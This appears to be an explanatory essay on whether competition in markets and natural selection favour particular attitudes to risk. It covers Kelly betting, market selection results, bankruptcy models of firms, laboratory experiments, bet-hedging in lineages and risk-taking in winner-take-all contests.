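No bettor in the table can be ruined outright. To add ruin, suppose that a trade contains many small firms of several types, and that firms of a given type each accept a chance *q* of failing in every period. Let r(q) be the rate at which surviving firms of that type expand or attract imitators. Failures remove a share *q* of them, so for small rates the type as a whole grows at about

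r(q) − q.

If r(q) flattens out as q increases, the fastest-growing type is the one for which r′(q) = 1, where one more percentage point of failure adds one point of expansion. With r(q) = 0.2√q, for example, the slope is 0.1/√q, which equals 1 when q is 1% per period. This type expands by 2%, loses 1% to failures and grows by 1%. Types that accept a failure rate of 0.25% or 2.25% both grow by 0.75%, and a type that accepts 4% does not grow at all.

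Every firm of the winning type eventually fails, after 100 periods on average. The type takes over because its survivors expand faster than its members fail. This happens only if firms fail separately. A hazard common to all types would lower every type's growth rate equally, without changing which type leads.

The winning failure rate depends on how much growth a type gains by taking more risk. If the growth formula were 0.4√q, where q is the chance of failure per period, the winning type would accept a 4% chance. The safest type would win if even the first small increase in risk added less growth than the extra failures took away, and the riskiest type would win if every further increase added more than they took away.

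### Markets where traders set the odds

Traders' demand sets the prices in a market, whereas a casino pays the same odds however people bet. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. Economists call these tickets Arrow securities, after Kenneth Arrow. If traders spend all their wealth on the two tickets each round, the price of the heads ticket is the average share of wealth they spend on it, weighted by each trader's wealth.

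If a trader spends a share *a* of their wealth on heads and heads comes up, their wealth is multiplied by *a* divided by the price. The price cancels out when we compare two traders, so only their shares and the true chances matter. At even odds, staking 20% of wealth on heads has the same result as spending 60% on heads tickets and 40% on tails tickets. The Kelly bettor divides their wealth in proportion to the true chances, and wealth divided this way grows faster than wealth divided any other way, whatever the prices are.

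In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley showed that selection works this way in a market for Arrow securities. A trader who saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else, and divides those savings among the securities according to the true probabilities, has the highest expected growth in wealth share. If only one trader does this, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would if no one else were in the market. This behaviour is consistent with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs. When saving rates are equal, selection therefore leads to the Kelly rule.

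However, saving can matter more than skill. Suppose one trader knows that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, another thinks the chance is 70%, and each divides their wealth between heads and tails accordingly. If both save everything, the mistaken trader's relative wealth falls by about 2.2% per round. But if the accurate trader spends 3% of their wealth each round and the mistaken trader spends nothing, the mistaken trader takes over the market.

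Selection also changes the bets on offer. If the trader with correct beliefs takes over the market, the heads ticket costs 60 cents. At that price neither ticket makes a profit on average, so the favourable bet that rewarded the Kelly fraction no longer exists.

Later work in evolutionary finance extends the result to assets that pay something in several states of the world. Suppose a share pays $3 after heads and $1 after tails, while a bond always pays $1. The share provides three quarters of the total payoff after heads and half after tails, or 65% on average, so an investor who follows the rule puts 65% of their wealth in the share. As Blume and Easley report, Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved in 2005 that such an investor drives out rivals who use other simple rules, provided that none of them ends up holding the market as a whole. The proof assumes that everyone reinvests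 the same fraction of their winnings.

Terje Lensberg and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé tested whether selection could produce the Kelly rule if no one started with it. In their computer simulations, investment rules mutated and recombined, and the successful ones reproduced. The population of rules approached the Kelly rule.

### Beliefs and patience instead of boldness

In the 1992 market, a trader with correct beliefs can be driven out for being too cautious. The result changes when traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that survival then depends only on a trader's beliefs and discount factor, regardless of attitude to risk. The discount factor measures how much the trader values future consumption compared with present consumption. Alvaro Sandroni reached a similar result in 2000. Both results require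 complete markets, in which traders can buy claims on every possible event, and Blume and Easley also require the economy's total income to stay within fixed bounds.

The reason lies in how traders share income when they can trade claims on everything. Let c_A and c_B be the consumption of traders A and B at time *t*, and let u′ be the extra utility that each gets from a little more consumption. Let β be a trader's discount factor and P the chance that the trader gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. After all worthwhile trades,

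u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = k × (β_B/β_A)^t × P_B/P_A,

where *k* is a constant. If A is right about the coin, B is wrong and both are equally patient, then P_B/P_A falls towards zero as the tosses mount up. The left side must also fall towards zero. A's extra utility cannot do so, because A can never consume more than the economy's bounded income. B's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption shrinks to nothing.

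The shape of B's utility affects only how fast B's consumption shrinks toward zero. If B has logarithmic utility and thinks heads has a 70% chance, B's consumption eventually halves about every 31 rounds. If B has the same belief but B's utility is minus one divided by consumption, which makes B more risk-averse, B's consumption eventually halves about every 61 rounds. Two traders with correct beliefs and equal patience can both survive even if one is much more risk-averse than the other.

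Blume and Easley also explain the result by what traders are willing to sell. Each trader thinks that almost all the long histories expected by someone with different beliefs are impossible, so they will trade everything they would own in those histories for more in the histories they expect. As the real history unfolds, the trader with correct beliefs collects what the others traded away.

A trader with wrong beliefs can outlast one with correct beliefs by being more patient. For example, a trader who believes in the 70% coin and has a discount factor of 0.98 outlasts a trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. In a later paper, Blume and Easley add that the conditions from the earlier work are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

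These results weaken the case that competition selects a level of risk. A complete market removes people who misjudge the odds and people who are impatient, but it can leave very different attitudes to risk in place. The bound on total income also matters, because if income grows forever, A's extra utility can fall to zero as well, and B need not vanish.

Prices that respond to traders are essential here. In 1991 De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate an asset market, but they assumed that trading did not affect prices. The 60% coin shows how this can happen. A cautious bettor with utility of minus one divided by wealth stakes about 10% of their wealth if they know the true chance, but about 21%, almost exactly the Kelly fraction, if they wrongly believe it is 70%. Their mistake cancels out their caution, so they outgrow a bettor with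 the same tastes and correct beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that if such traders dominated a market where trading set the prices, those prices would reflect their error, and better-informed traders might exploit it.

Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset, its price may rise so high that traders with correct beliefs prefer to consume more now and save less. Saving less is the right choice for them, but it can drive them out of the market while the optimists survive. Sandroni noted that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs still do well in such markets.

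### Competing while learning the odds

Traders rarely know the true chances of each outcome at first. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) examines which traders survive when they learn these chances in different ways. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible explanations, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as results come in. A no-regret learner makes no assumption about how the results arise, and adjusts its investments so that its average growth approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Regret is the total amount by which the logarithm of its wealth falls short of that strategy's.

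Easley and colleagues proved that a trader survives in a market only if its regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. This is stricter than the usual standard in computer science, which counts a learner as successful if its regret per round falls to zero. Suppose one trader's regret stays constant while another's grows as half the logarithm of the number of rounds. The second trader's regret per round soon becomes negligible, but its wealth relative to the first trader's falls to a tenth of its starting value after 100 rounds and to a hundredth after 10,000.

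A Bayesian learner whose finite list of explanations includes the true one has constant expected regret, so it drives out a no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing. It can lose this advantage if the list omits the truth. For example, a Bayesian learner that considers only a 50% or 65% chance of heads settles on 65%. Its wealth relative to someone who knows the truth then halves about every 129 rounds, and a no-regret learner eventually drives it out. Easley and colleagues found the same outcome for a Bayesian learner that makes small random errors when weighing new evidence against old, even if the errors average zero.

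A change in the odds can be just as harmful, because a Bayesian learner may have become so sure of one explanation that it responds too slowly when another becomes true. Easley and colleagues propose never letting the weight on any explanation fall too close to zero. Regret then stays constant while conditions are stable and grows only slowly after a shift. Selection during a long calm period favours traders who commit fully to what they have learned, including those who would adapt badly later.

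### Rivals who affect one another

The results so far assume that no trader is large enough to influence prices deliberately. When there are few competitors, a firm can gain ground by hurting its rivals. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may outlast its rivals by giving up profit if this harms them more than it harms the firm. Because the firm can gain this advantage while lowering its own chance of survival, the risk level that survives in such a market may be too high even for the firm that chose it.

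Competitors may also aim directly at a larger share of the market. Suppose two players bet on one toss of the 60% coin. The first wants the highest average share of their combined wealth after the toss, and the second stakes 5% of its wealth. The first player should stake about 20% if it starts with half the combined wealth, about 81% if it starts with a tenth, and about 13% if it starts with nine tenths. But if the second player stakes the Kelly fraction of 20%, the first player's best stake is also 20%, however the wealth is divided.

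In 2018, Andrew Lo, Allen Orr and Ruixun Zhang found that the Kelly rule maximises relative wealth only under certain conditions, and that an investor's starting share of wealth affects how far the best strategy departs from the rule. Prizes that go only to the leader can lead poorer competitors to take even more risk. A bettor who kept staking 81% of their wealth would almost certainly be ruined in the long run, so selection can later eliminate the stake that maximises next round's share.

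Selection can also leave a stable mixture of types. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models disciplined traders and traders who follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, so they do best when they are rare. The others benefit from disciplined traders, who make it easier to buy and sell and keep prices closer to an asset's value. With one set of illustrative numbers, the market always settles at 37.5% disciplined traders. If each type instead harms the other, the same 37.5% becomes a tipping point, and which type takes over depends on which side of it the market starts. Zhang assumes these effects and does not estimate them from data, so the model shows only that a stable mixture is possible.

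### Why profit-maximising firms disappear

Friedman's claim was about firms, which, unlike the bettors above, can pay money out to their owners. In early models by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson, firms that maximised profit reinvested their earnings, grew fastest and dominated the market. Those models held prices fixed and gave all firms the same technology. Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) added uncertain earnings and bankruptcy, and reached the opposite conclusion.

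In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a stock of capital that rises with its earnings and falls with its losses and its payments to investors. Earnings are random, with an average *m* and a variance *s* per year. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payments to investors, discounted at the market rate of interest. If profit meant earnings instead, the firm would do best by never paying anything out, and investors would get no return.

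A profit-maximising firm has to decide when to pay money out to its owners. A dollar kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each further dollar adds less protection. A dollar is therefore worth more in the firm than in the owners' hands only while capital is below some level, b*. The best policy is to pay nothing below b* and to pay out everything above it at once.

This policy makes failure certain. Capital never exceeds b*, and each time it reaches that level there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it returns. The firm faces this chance again and again, so it almost surely fails, and the average time until it does is finite. A firm that keeps part of its earnings can avoid this, because its growing reserve makes ruin less and less likely. If it starts with capital *y* and pays out a steady amount *w* that is less than *m*, its chance of surviving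 for ever is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

Take a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, when interest is 5%. The best level of b* for these invented figures is about $8.4 million. A firm that starts with this amount has the following prospects:

| Payment policy | Expected value to owners | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | $20 million | 0% |
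| $0.8 million a year | $13.4 million | 57% |
| $0.5 million a year | $9.4 million | 88% |
| Nothing | $0 | 98% |

The firm that is certain to fail eventually is worth the most to its owners. It lasts about 120 years on average, so it is far from reckless. If the standard deviation of its earnings were $4 million, it would keep a larger reserve of about $14.4 million but last only about 26 years.

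Dutta and Radner also let firms choose how risky their business is. When its capital is close to zero, a profit-maximising firm behaves as if it cared only about survival and chooses the activity with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. As its capital grows, it accepts more risk, and when its capital reaches b* it chooses the activity with the highest average earnings, even if that activity is very volatile. So the same firm can take very different levels of risk as its capital changes, while always aiming to maximise profit.

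#### Would anyone finance a cautious firm?

Friedman's defenders could reply that investors would refuse to finance firms that do not maximise profit. Dutta and Radner therefore added a capital market where investors care only about expected returns. Suppose a firm could return an expected $1.50 for each dollar invested, but investors require only $1.20. The firm can raise money by promising them 80% of what a profit-maximising firm would pay out. The entrepreneur may take the other 20% or leave it in the business.

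If the entrepreneur leaves this money in the firm, the firm always has at least as much capital as a profit-maximising twin with the same luck, so it may still have money when the twin fails. From then on, it can pay out less than it earns on average and has a positive chance of surviving for ever. Its investors have still received the return the market required.

This works only for firms that could earn more than the market return. Dutta and Radner showed that such firms will exist if firms differ enough in productivity, or if starting a firm has no unrecoverable costs. If everyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, competition would raise the return investors require to the highest possible, and they would finance only profit-maximising firms. But even a short delay in copying lets some cautious firms raise money.

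The last step assumes that a similar group of new firms enters the market every year, and that each group includes some firms that will survive for ever. The number of these survivors keeps growing, while the number of profit-maximising firms levels off because old ones fail about as fast as new ones arrive. The share of profit-maximising firms in the market therefore falls towards zero.

Firms that survive for ever may take a very long time to take over a market. If ten profit-maximising firms enter each year and last 120 years on average, the market will eventually hold about 1,200 of them. If each year's entrants also include one firm that will survive for ever, such firms will take about 1,200 years to match them in number. Few markets stay the same for that long. The result is more relevant to volatile trades, where profit-maximising firms fail sooner.

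The outcome could also change if firms can raise new capital or be taken over. Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that raises more capital when it runs out will still close eventually if doing so becomes more expensive each time. A cautious firm with a large reserve may attract a buyer who wants to pay the money out. Dutta and Radner accept that this threat could limit such reserves, especially where takeovers are cheap.

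Which type has taken over also depends on whether one counts firms or money. Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, studied a population whose members meet at random and play against one another. Some try to maximise expected profit in each encounter, while others try to maximise their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. In equilibrium, the survival-seekers always make up more than half of the population, but the profit-seekers hold at least half of the wealth.

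### An experiment on survival and profit

The economist Ryan Oprea turned Dutta and Radner's model into a laboratory game. Each player managed an account that started with 40 units of cash. The balance rose or fell by a fixed amount five times a second, and rises were slightly more likely. Before each period, the player set a limit on how much cash the account could hold. The computer withdrew anything above the limit and counted it as the player's earnings. A player whose cash ran out was bankrupt until the next period. Each period ended at a random moment, when any cash left in the account disappeared.

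In *Supplement to “Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”* (Oprea, 2014), players received 5 cents for each unit they withdrew beyond the first 30 in a period, and nothing for surviving. The main experiment lasted 40 periods and had two versions. The most profitable limit was 7 in both, but players who chose it usually avoided bankruptcy in the high-survival version and survived only 15% of the time in the low-survival version.

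*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* reports that players in the high-survival version moved decisively towards the best limit, while those in the low-survival version held too much cash throughout. Haghani and Dewey's players showed no sign of learning the right stake for their coin in half an hour, but Oprea's players learned to make money when doing so also kept them in the game.

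Risk aversion does not explain the excess cash. Cash left in the account could be lost through bad luck or when the period ended, while withdrawn cash was safe. A player who disliked uncertain earnings should therefore have set a lower limit. Oprea calculated that the best limit in the low-survival version falls from 7 to 4 for a moderately risk-averse player and to 2 for a more risk-averse one. An extremely risk-averse player should withdraw everything immediately and go bankrupt. Players who raised their limits above 7 were accepting earnings that were lower on average and less certain in exchange for a better chance of survival.

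More feedback did not remove the habit. In another test, 23 players set one limit for four separate accounts at once, while 11 players managed a single account. An account with the best limit, about 10.8, survived 33% of the time, so at least one of four such accounts would survive about 80% of the time. After 50 periods, the median limit was still about 23 for players with four accounts and 24.5 for those with one.

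Another 130 players could pause the game and change their limit at any time. Oprea gave them four versions, with a best limit of about 10.8 or 22 and a survival rate at that limit of about 33% or 88%. Players ended up near the best limit in both versions where survival was likely. In the two where it was unlikely, they chose similar limits, which were far above the best one in both cases. These players had a non-financial reason to avoid bankruptcy, since it left them with nothing to do until the next period. But players in the main experiment also held too much cash, even though they could make no further decisions once a period began, whether or not they survived.

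The game had no rivals or selection, so it cannot show that competition produced this preference for survival. But if managers bring the same preference to their firms, some firms will keep more capital than profit alone would justify, which gives Dutta and Radner's market the variety it requires. Those firms will earn less for their owners on average but will be more likely to stay in business.

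## How natural selection shapes attitudes to risk

Oprea's players already wanted to avoid bankruptcy when they entered the laboratory. People may have inherited part of their attitude to risk, and if so, natural selection was shaping it long before markets existed. Researchers who study this possibility count offspring instead of money. They compare *lineages*, each made up of a parent and all its descendants. A firm that stakes its wealth gets one result per round, while a lineage gets one for each living member, unless a single event determines the result for all of them.

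### One gamble, drawn separately or together

Suppose each parent reproduces alone, lives for one generation and leaves either 3 offspring or 0.5 on average, with equal chance. If the risk is independent for each parent, about half of a large lineage does well in every generation, and the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.75 per generation. If the risk is common, as when the weather affects all parents alike, the lineage triples in a good generation and halves in a bad one. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 1.5, so its long-run growth factor per generation is √1.5, or about 1.22. After ten generations, 100 parents have about 26,900 descendants under independent risk, but only about 760 under common risk if five generations were good and five bad.

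Each parent faces the same odds whether the risks are independent or common. A rival lineage whose members always leave 1.5 offspring falls behind one that takes risks independently. If the risk-takers all share the same risk, the safe lineage is ahead about 83% of the time after ten generations and about 99% after a hundred. A firm that reinvests everything is in the same position as the lineage under common risk, even if its luck is independent of its rivals', because it has no relatives whose good results could offset its bad ones.

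A shared risk of leaving no offspring is worse still. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, imagine a place where the sun shines in 80% of generations and it rains in the rest. One action produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. Individuals do best on average by always betting on sunshine, but a lineage that does so dies out the first time it rains. The fastest-growing lineage bets on sunshine 80% of the time and grows by a factor of about 1.82 per generation. The Kelly bettor divides wealth between heads and tails tickets in the same way.

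Zhang and colleagues consider long-run growth a more compelling criterion in biology than in investing. Samuelson's objection to Kelly's rule is not persuasive in biology, because a lineage has no preferences to satisfy.

### Robson's result

The economist Arthur Robson based a theory of attitudes to risk on this difference in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996). In an unchanging environment, selection favours the type with the most offspring on average. Robson found that in a changing environment, the favoured type is strictly less averse to independent risk than to risk correlated across all individuals.

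This conflicts with expected utility theory, because an individual of the favoured type can value two gambles differently even when they offer it the same odds. It may even choose a gamble that is worse for itself. In the weather example, an individual that bets on rain has a 20% chance of three offspring when it could have had an 80% chance.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and the risk of extinction from advanced AI, draws on later work by Robson and Larry Samuelson to suggest that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity would accept the same risk of extinction. Reproduction can make up for an individual's death, which gives an evolutionary reason for such a difference but does not show that people's attitudes actually differ in this way.

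How much selection penalises common risk also depends on how suddenly the shocks arrive. In the examples above, one draw determines how a whole generation fares. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes let births and deaths happen continuously. Good and bad spells then raise and lower the population's growth rate, and long-run growth is the average of these rates. Selection therefore penalises common risk no more than independent risk, provided that birth and death rates do not depend on age.

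Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters separately because disasters cut the population all at once. The penalty for shared risk remains in this case. A disaster that kills half the population once a century, on average, lowers growth by about 0.69% a year. If each individual instead faces a separate 0.5% risk of death every year, growth falls by only 0.5%.

### Spreading the risk within a lineage

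Biologists use the term *bet-hedging* for a lineage reducing its exposure to shared risks by varying what its members do. For example, a plant whose seeds germinate in different years does not lose all its offspring to one drought.

In an experiment published in 2009, Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues observed bet-hedging evolve in bacteria. They kept twelve populations in conditions that continually favoured new forms. In most of the populations, new forms kept arising by mutation. Bet-hedging evolved in only two, where a type that switched rapidly and at random between forms arose and persisted.

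A lineage can also hedge by producing individuals with different attitudes to risk. Suppose everyone in a generation chooses between 1.5 offspring for certain and the common gamble on 3 or 0.5. The long-run growth factor is 1.22 if all of them gamble and 1.5 if none do. If a quarter gamble, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.875 in good generations and 1.25 in bad ones, for a long-run factor of about 1.53.

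Heller and Nehama (2023) proved in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that the best share of gamblers depends on the safe alternative. In this example, everyone should gamble if the safe option gives less than about 0.86 offspring, the harmonic mean of 3 and 0.5, and nobody should gamble if it gives more than 1.75. Between these values, the best share falls steadily as the safe option improves. Members who differ in their aversion to risk can produce the best share each time without coordination, because each switches to the safe option at a different point.

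Economists measure this aversion with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for somebody who cares only about the average, 1 for somebody with logarithmic utility, like the Kelly bettor, and 2 for somebody whose utility is minus one divided by the outcome. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million generations, each with a new random choice between a safe and a risky option, and compared populations by how much growth they lost relative to the best possible mixture:

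| Attitudes in the population | Growth lost |
|---|---|
| Coefficients spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |
| Everyone at 1 | 2.1% |
| Everyone at 2 | 7.6% |
| Everyone at 0 | 7.7% |
| Everyone always plays safe | 29.8% |
| Everyone always gambles | 30.2% |

Logarithmic utility is the best single attitude to risk, but the mixed population outgrows one with only that attitude by about 2% per generation, so after a hundred generations the mixed population is more than seven times as large. This weakens the claim that selection leads to one winning level of risk, since here it favours a wide range of levels.

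In Heller and Nehama's model, the band survives only because all of its members carry the same genes, which make some individuals bold and others cautious. If bold parents had only bold children and cautious parents only cautious ones, the cautious branch in the example would grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation and the bold one by 1.22, and the mixture would disappear.

As evidence from people, Heller and Nehama cite Martin Halek and Joseph Eisenhauer's analysis of life insurance data, in which about 80% of the population had coefficients between 0 and 2. This fits the prediction loosely, but the data concern money while the model concerns offspring, and differences in upbringing could produce a similar spread.

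### When success runs in families

Children can also inherit the outcome of a risk from their parents. For example, a child who learns to forage from its mother inherits her technique, whether good or bad. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) calls this kind of risk *heritable*. Its outcomes are correlated between parents and their children but not between families.

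Suppose that a tenth of all techniques allow a birth rate of 5% a year, the rest allow no births, and nobody dies. If children's techniques are unrelated to their parents', the population grows by 0.5% a year. If children instead keep their parents' technique, and each individual switches to a new random one about once a century, Heller and Robson's formula gives growth of about 4.1% a year, because families with the good technique multiply until they make up about 82% of the population.

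When risk is heritable, selection favours gambles with a rare but very good outcome. But each extra unit of food usually adds fewer births than the last, which makes gambling less favourable. Suppose that the yearly birth rate, in percent, is the square root of the food supply, and that a technique lasts 50 years on average. One unit of food for certain gives growth of 1% a year. An even chance of two units or nothing gives about 0.93%, so selection favours refusing it. A 1% chance of a hundred units gives about 8%, so selection favours taking it, although the average amount of food is the same in all three cases.

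Heller and Robson conclude that selection should make people averse to most gambles but fond of highly skewed ones, which offer a small chance of a large prize. They point to people who are generally cautious but still buy lottery tickets. If so, the same person can take too little or too much risk to maximize the long-run growth of their money, depending on how skewed the gamble is.

These growth rates assume an unlimited number of families. Suppose each family either quadruples in size or dies out in each period, with equal chance. A family's expected size doubles each period, but any finite number of families are all certain to die out eventually.

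Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 people in 300 families, with all members of a family sharing the same luck. When people rarely moved between families, one or two successful families came to contain most of the population, so risks that had been independent became shared. The next stretch of bad luck in those families hit nearly everybody, and in the simulations shown the population died out after thousands of years. When people changed families as often as the families' luck changed, no family held more than about 2% of the population. This kept the risks spread out, and the population kept growing.

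### Small populations play safer

Small populations can evolve risk aversion even when risks are independent and the gambles are fair. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) simulated individuals who gambled once in their lives. An individual with strategy χ received 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise got nothing, so every strategy had an average payoff of 1. Individuals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring inherited their strategy, except for 1% that received a random new one.

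The simulations ran for 1,000 generations, and the researchers compared strategies at generation 950. With no selection, the average χ would have been 0.5. In populations of 100 it was about 0.69, so safer gambles had spread. Populations of 50 also evolved a clear preference for safety, while those of 5,000 and 10,000 showed little or none.

The biologist John Gillespie had explained this effect in the 1970s. In a population of size *N*, the effective fitness of a type is approximately its average number of offspring minus the variance divided by *N*. At χ = 0.5 the variance is 1, so the risky type has a disadvantage of 1% in a population of 100 and 0.01% in one of 10,000. Mutation in these simulations reassigned 1% of offspring at random in every generation, enough to outweigh the 0.01% disadvantage. The absence of risk aversion in large populations may therefore depend partly on the mutation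 rate Hintze and colleagues chose.

They also divided 16,384 individuals into 128 groups of 128, and risk aversion evolved at every rate of migration between groups they tried. They suggest that humans became risk-averse in this way because our ancestors lived for a long time in groups of about 150. But the effect weakened when individuals gambled many times in their lives or had little at stake, so it could explain caution only about rare and important gambles, such as competing for a mate.

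Risk shared by a whole population also makes small populations evolve towards safety, because they can go extinct. In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026) simulated organisms whose environment switched at random between good and harsh. One form of the organism bred fast in good times and died fast in harsh ones, while the other bred more slowly but survived harsh times better. Populations grew fastest when about 80% of offspring were the fast form, but went extinct least often when almost none were. Populations of at most 100 evolved a mix between these two. Larger ones came closer to the mix that maximises growth, because extinction is much rarer in larger populations, while the growth rate hardly depends on population size.

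Some simulations favour risk neutrality or risk seeking over caution. In *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (Pulcu, 2017), 45,000 agents with 15 strategies competed for 100 generations in each of 10,000 volatile environments. The agents' choices were partly random, so they sometimes chose the option they valued less. At the level of randomness where competition was closest, a risk-neutral strategy came to dominate in about 50% of environments and a risk-seeking one in about 48%. When 480 strategies competed, the best was strongly risk-seeking. This may be because risk seekers exaggerate the difference between large and small rewards, which makes them less likely to pick the smaller one by mistake. Pulcu suggests a parallel with day-traders but did not test it in the simulations. Selection can also favour risk-taking when the winner takes all, a case Eddie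 Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer analysed.

### From lineages to firms and states

The difference between independent and common risk also applies to firms if new owners take over the premises of failed ones and copy the habits of successful ones. Restaurants that take independent risks then resemble the lineage that grows by a factor of 1.75, while restaurants that all depend on the same tourist season resemble the lineage that grows by a factor of 1.22.

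This analogy holds only if firms copy each other faithfully. Zhang and colleagues assume that offspring behave exactly like their parents, but a new firm may copy a rival's menu and overlook its cautious borrowing. Heller and Nehama also assume that a type's number of offspring does not depend on how common the type is. That assumption fails in a market where each additional bold firm lowers the price that all of them can charge.

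A mix of attitudes to risk is beneficial only if gains and losses are pooled. An investor who owns both bold and cautious businesses can pool the proceeds each year and divide them again in the best proportions. Independent firms keep their own gains and losses, so the mix that would make the whole industry grow fastest may not last. A restaurant chain that opens copies of its most successful branch is a closer counterpart to heritable risk. Like the large families in Heller and Robson's simulations, the chain grows quickly and comes to depend on a single recipe.

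Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues started a new population whenever one died out, and averaged over all of them. Their results for small populations therefore apply to an industry with five firms only if somebody can rebuild it after all five have failed. Otherwise, the results don't show that a handful of rival firms will end up more cautious than a crowd.

States fit these models poorly because there are only about two hundred of them, they seldom disappear, and one that does is rarely replaced by a copy of a successful state. States do imitate each other's policies, but that is learning rather than selection. Natural selection may still affect the risks that states take, because their leaders' attitudes to risk evolved in gambles over food and mates.

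## Contests that reward more risk

In the markets and lineages described so far, a competitor that did slightly worse than its rivals got slightly less than they did. Patent races and elections often reward only the winner, so a competitor that finishes second gets no more than one that fails completely. Much higher levels of risk are then worthwhile, because a competitor that fails loses only a prize it probably would not have won anyway.

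### The fastest survivor

Suppose each of *N* rivals secretly chooses a pace *x* between 0 and 1 and crashes with probability *x*, independently of the others. The fastest survivor wins a prize of 1. If everyone crashes, nobody gets the prize.

The rivals cannot all settle on the same pace. If everyone chose 0.3, a rival who switched to 0.31 would win whenever it survived. If everyone chose 1, they would all crash, and a rival who switched to 0 would win. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching, the rivals pick their pace at random from a range. Every pace in that range must give the same expected prize, *v*, because the rivals would avoid any pace that gave less.

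Let *p* be a rival's average chance of crashing. A rival at pace 0 never crashes but wins only if all the others do, so

v = p^(N−1).

Somebody wins unless everyone crashes, so the expected prizes of all *N* rivals add up to

Nv = 1 − p^N.

The first equation gives p = v^(1/(N−1)), which makes p^N equal to v × v^(1/(N−1)). Putting this into the second equation and dividing by *v* gives

1/v − v^(1/(N−1)) = N.

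The fastest pace anyone chooses is 1 − *v*. A driver at that pace beats every other survivor, so its expected prize, *v*, equals its chance of surviving. With two drivers, *v* and the chance that a given driver crashes, *p*, both equal √2 − 1, or about 41%. A driver at the slowest possible pace wins only if the other crashes, which happens about 41% of the time. A driver at that fastest pace crashes about 59% of the time and wins otherwise.

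| Rivals | Average chance of crashing | Fastest pace chosen | Expected prize for each | Chance that all crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 3 | 53% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 15% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

Rivals take more risk in a larger field, because somebody else will probably go fast and survive. There is still a limit, since a rival that is sure to crash cannot win. With ten rivals, nearly eight crash, but the prize goes unclaimed less often than with two. A sponsor who only wants a winner would therefore welcome more entrants, but whoever pays for the damage would not.

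The game descends from the "silent duel", in which two marksmen walk towards each other and neither can tell whether the other has fired. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied such games between 1948 and 1952. In *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, Alpern and Howard (2017) solved the version for any number of players, including cases where everyone gets something if they all fail. If two rivals share the prize when both crash, the average chance of crashing rises from 41% to 50%. Promising to rescue everyone if they all fail therefore leads each player to take more risk.

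The rivals may also face a common risk, such as ice that stops every car above a certain pace. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (Abraham, 2023) gives formulas for this case. With two rivals, each is a little more careful, so the average chance of crashing falls to 37%, but the chance that both crash rises from 17% to 26%.

### Gambling for first place

Contestants can also take on risk gradually, by carrying on when they could stop. In a contest that Christian Seel and Philipp Strack introduced in 2013, each contestant watches a private balance rise and fall at random and decides when to stop. Anyone whose balance reaches zero is bankrupt, and the highest final balance wins. According to *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (2014), contestants in this model can see neither their rivals' balances nor when their rivals stop. They want the best chance of having the highest return,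 which *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (2013) contrasts with wanting a high return.

*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) gives formulas for contestants' final balances. Suppose ten fund managers compete for one bonus, and each starts with $100 in an asset whose value has no trend and a standard deviation of $20 a year. The average final balance is still $100, but each manager has an even chance of finishing with less than $2, and the winner finishes with $526 on average.

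If the asset instead lost $4 a year on average, a manager who wanted to protect the money would stop at once. In the contest, the ten managers would carry on for about 13 years on average and finish with about $47 each. With only two managers, each would finish with about $91. Seel and Strack found that a slight downward trend can cause large losses, and can do more damage than a steep one. If the asset lost $50 a year, the ten managers would stop after about six months on average and keep about $75 each.

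### When selection favours gamblers

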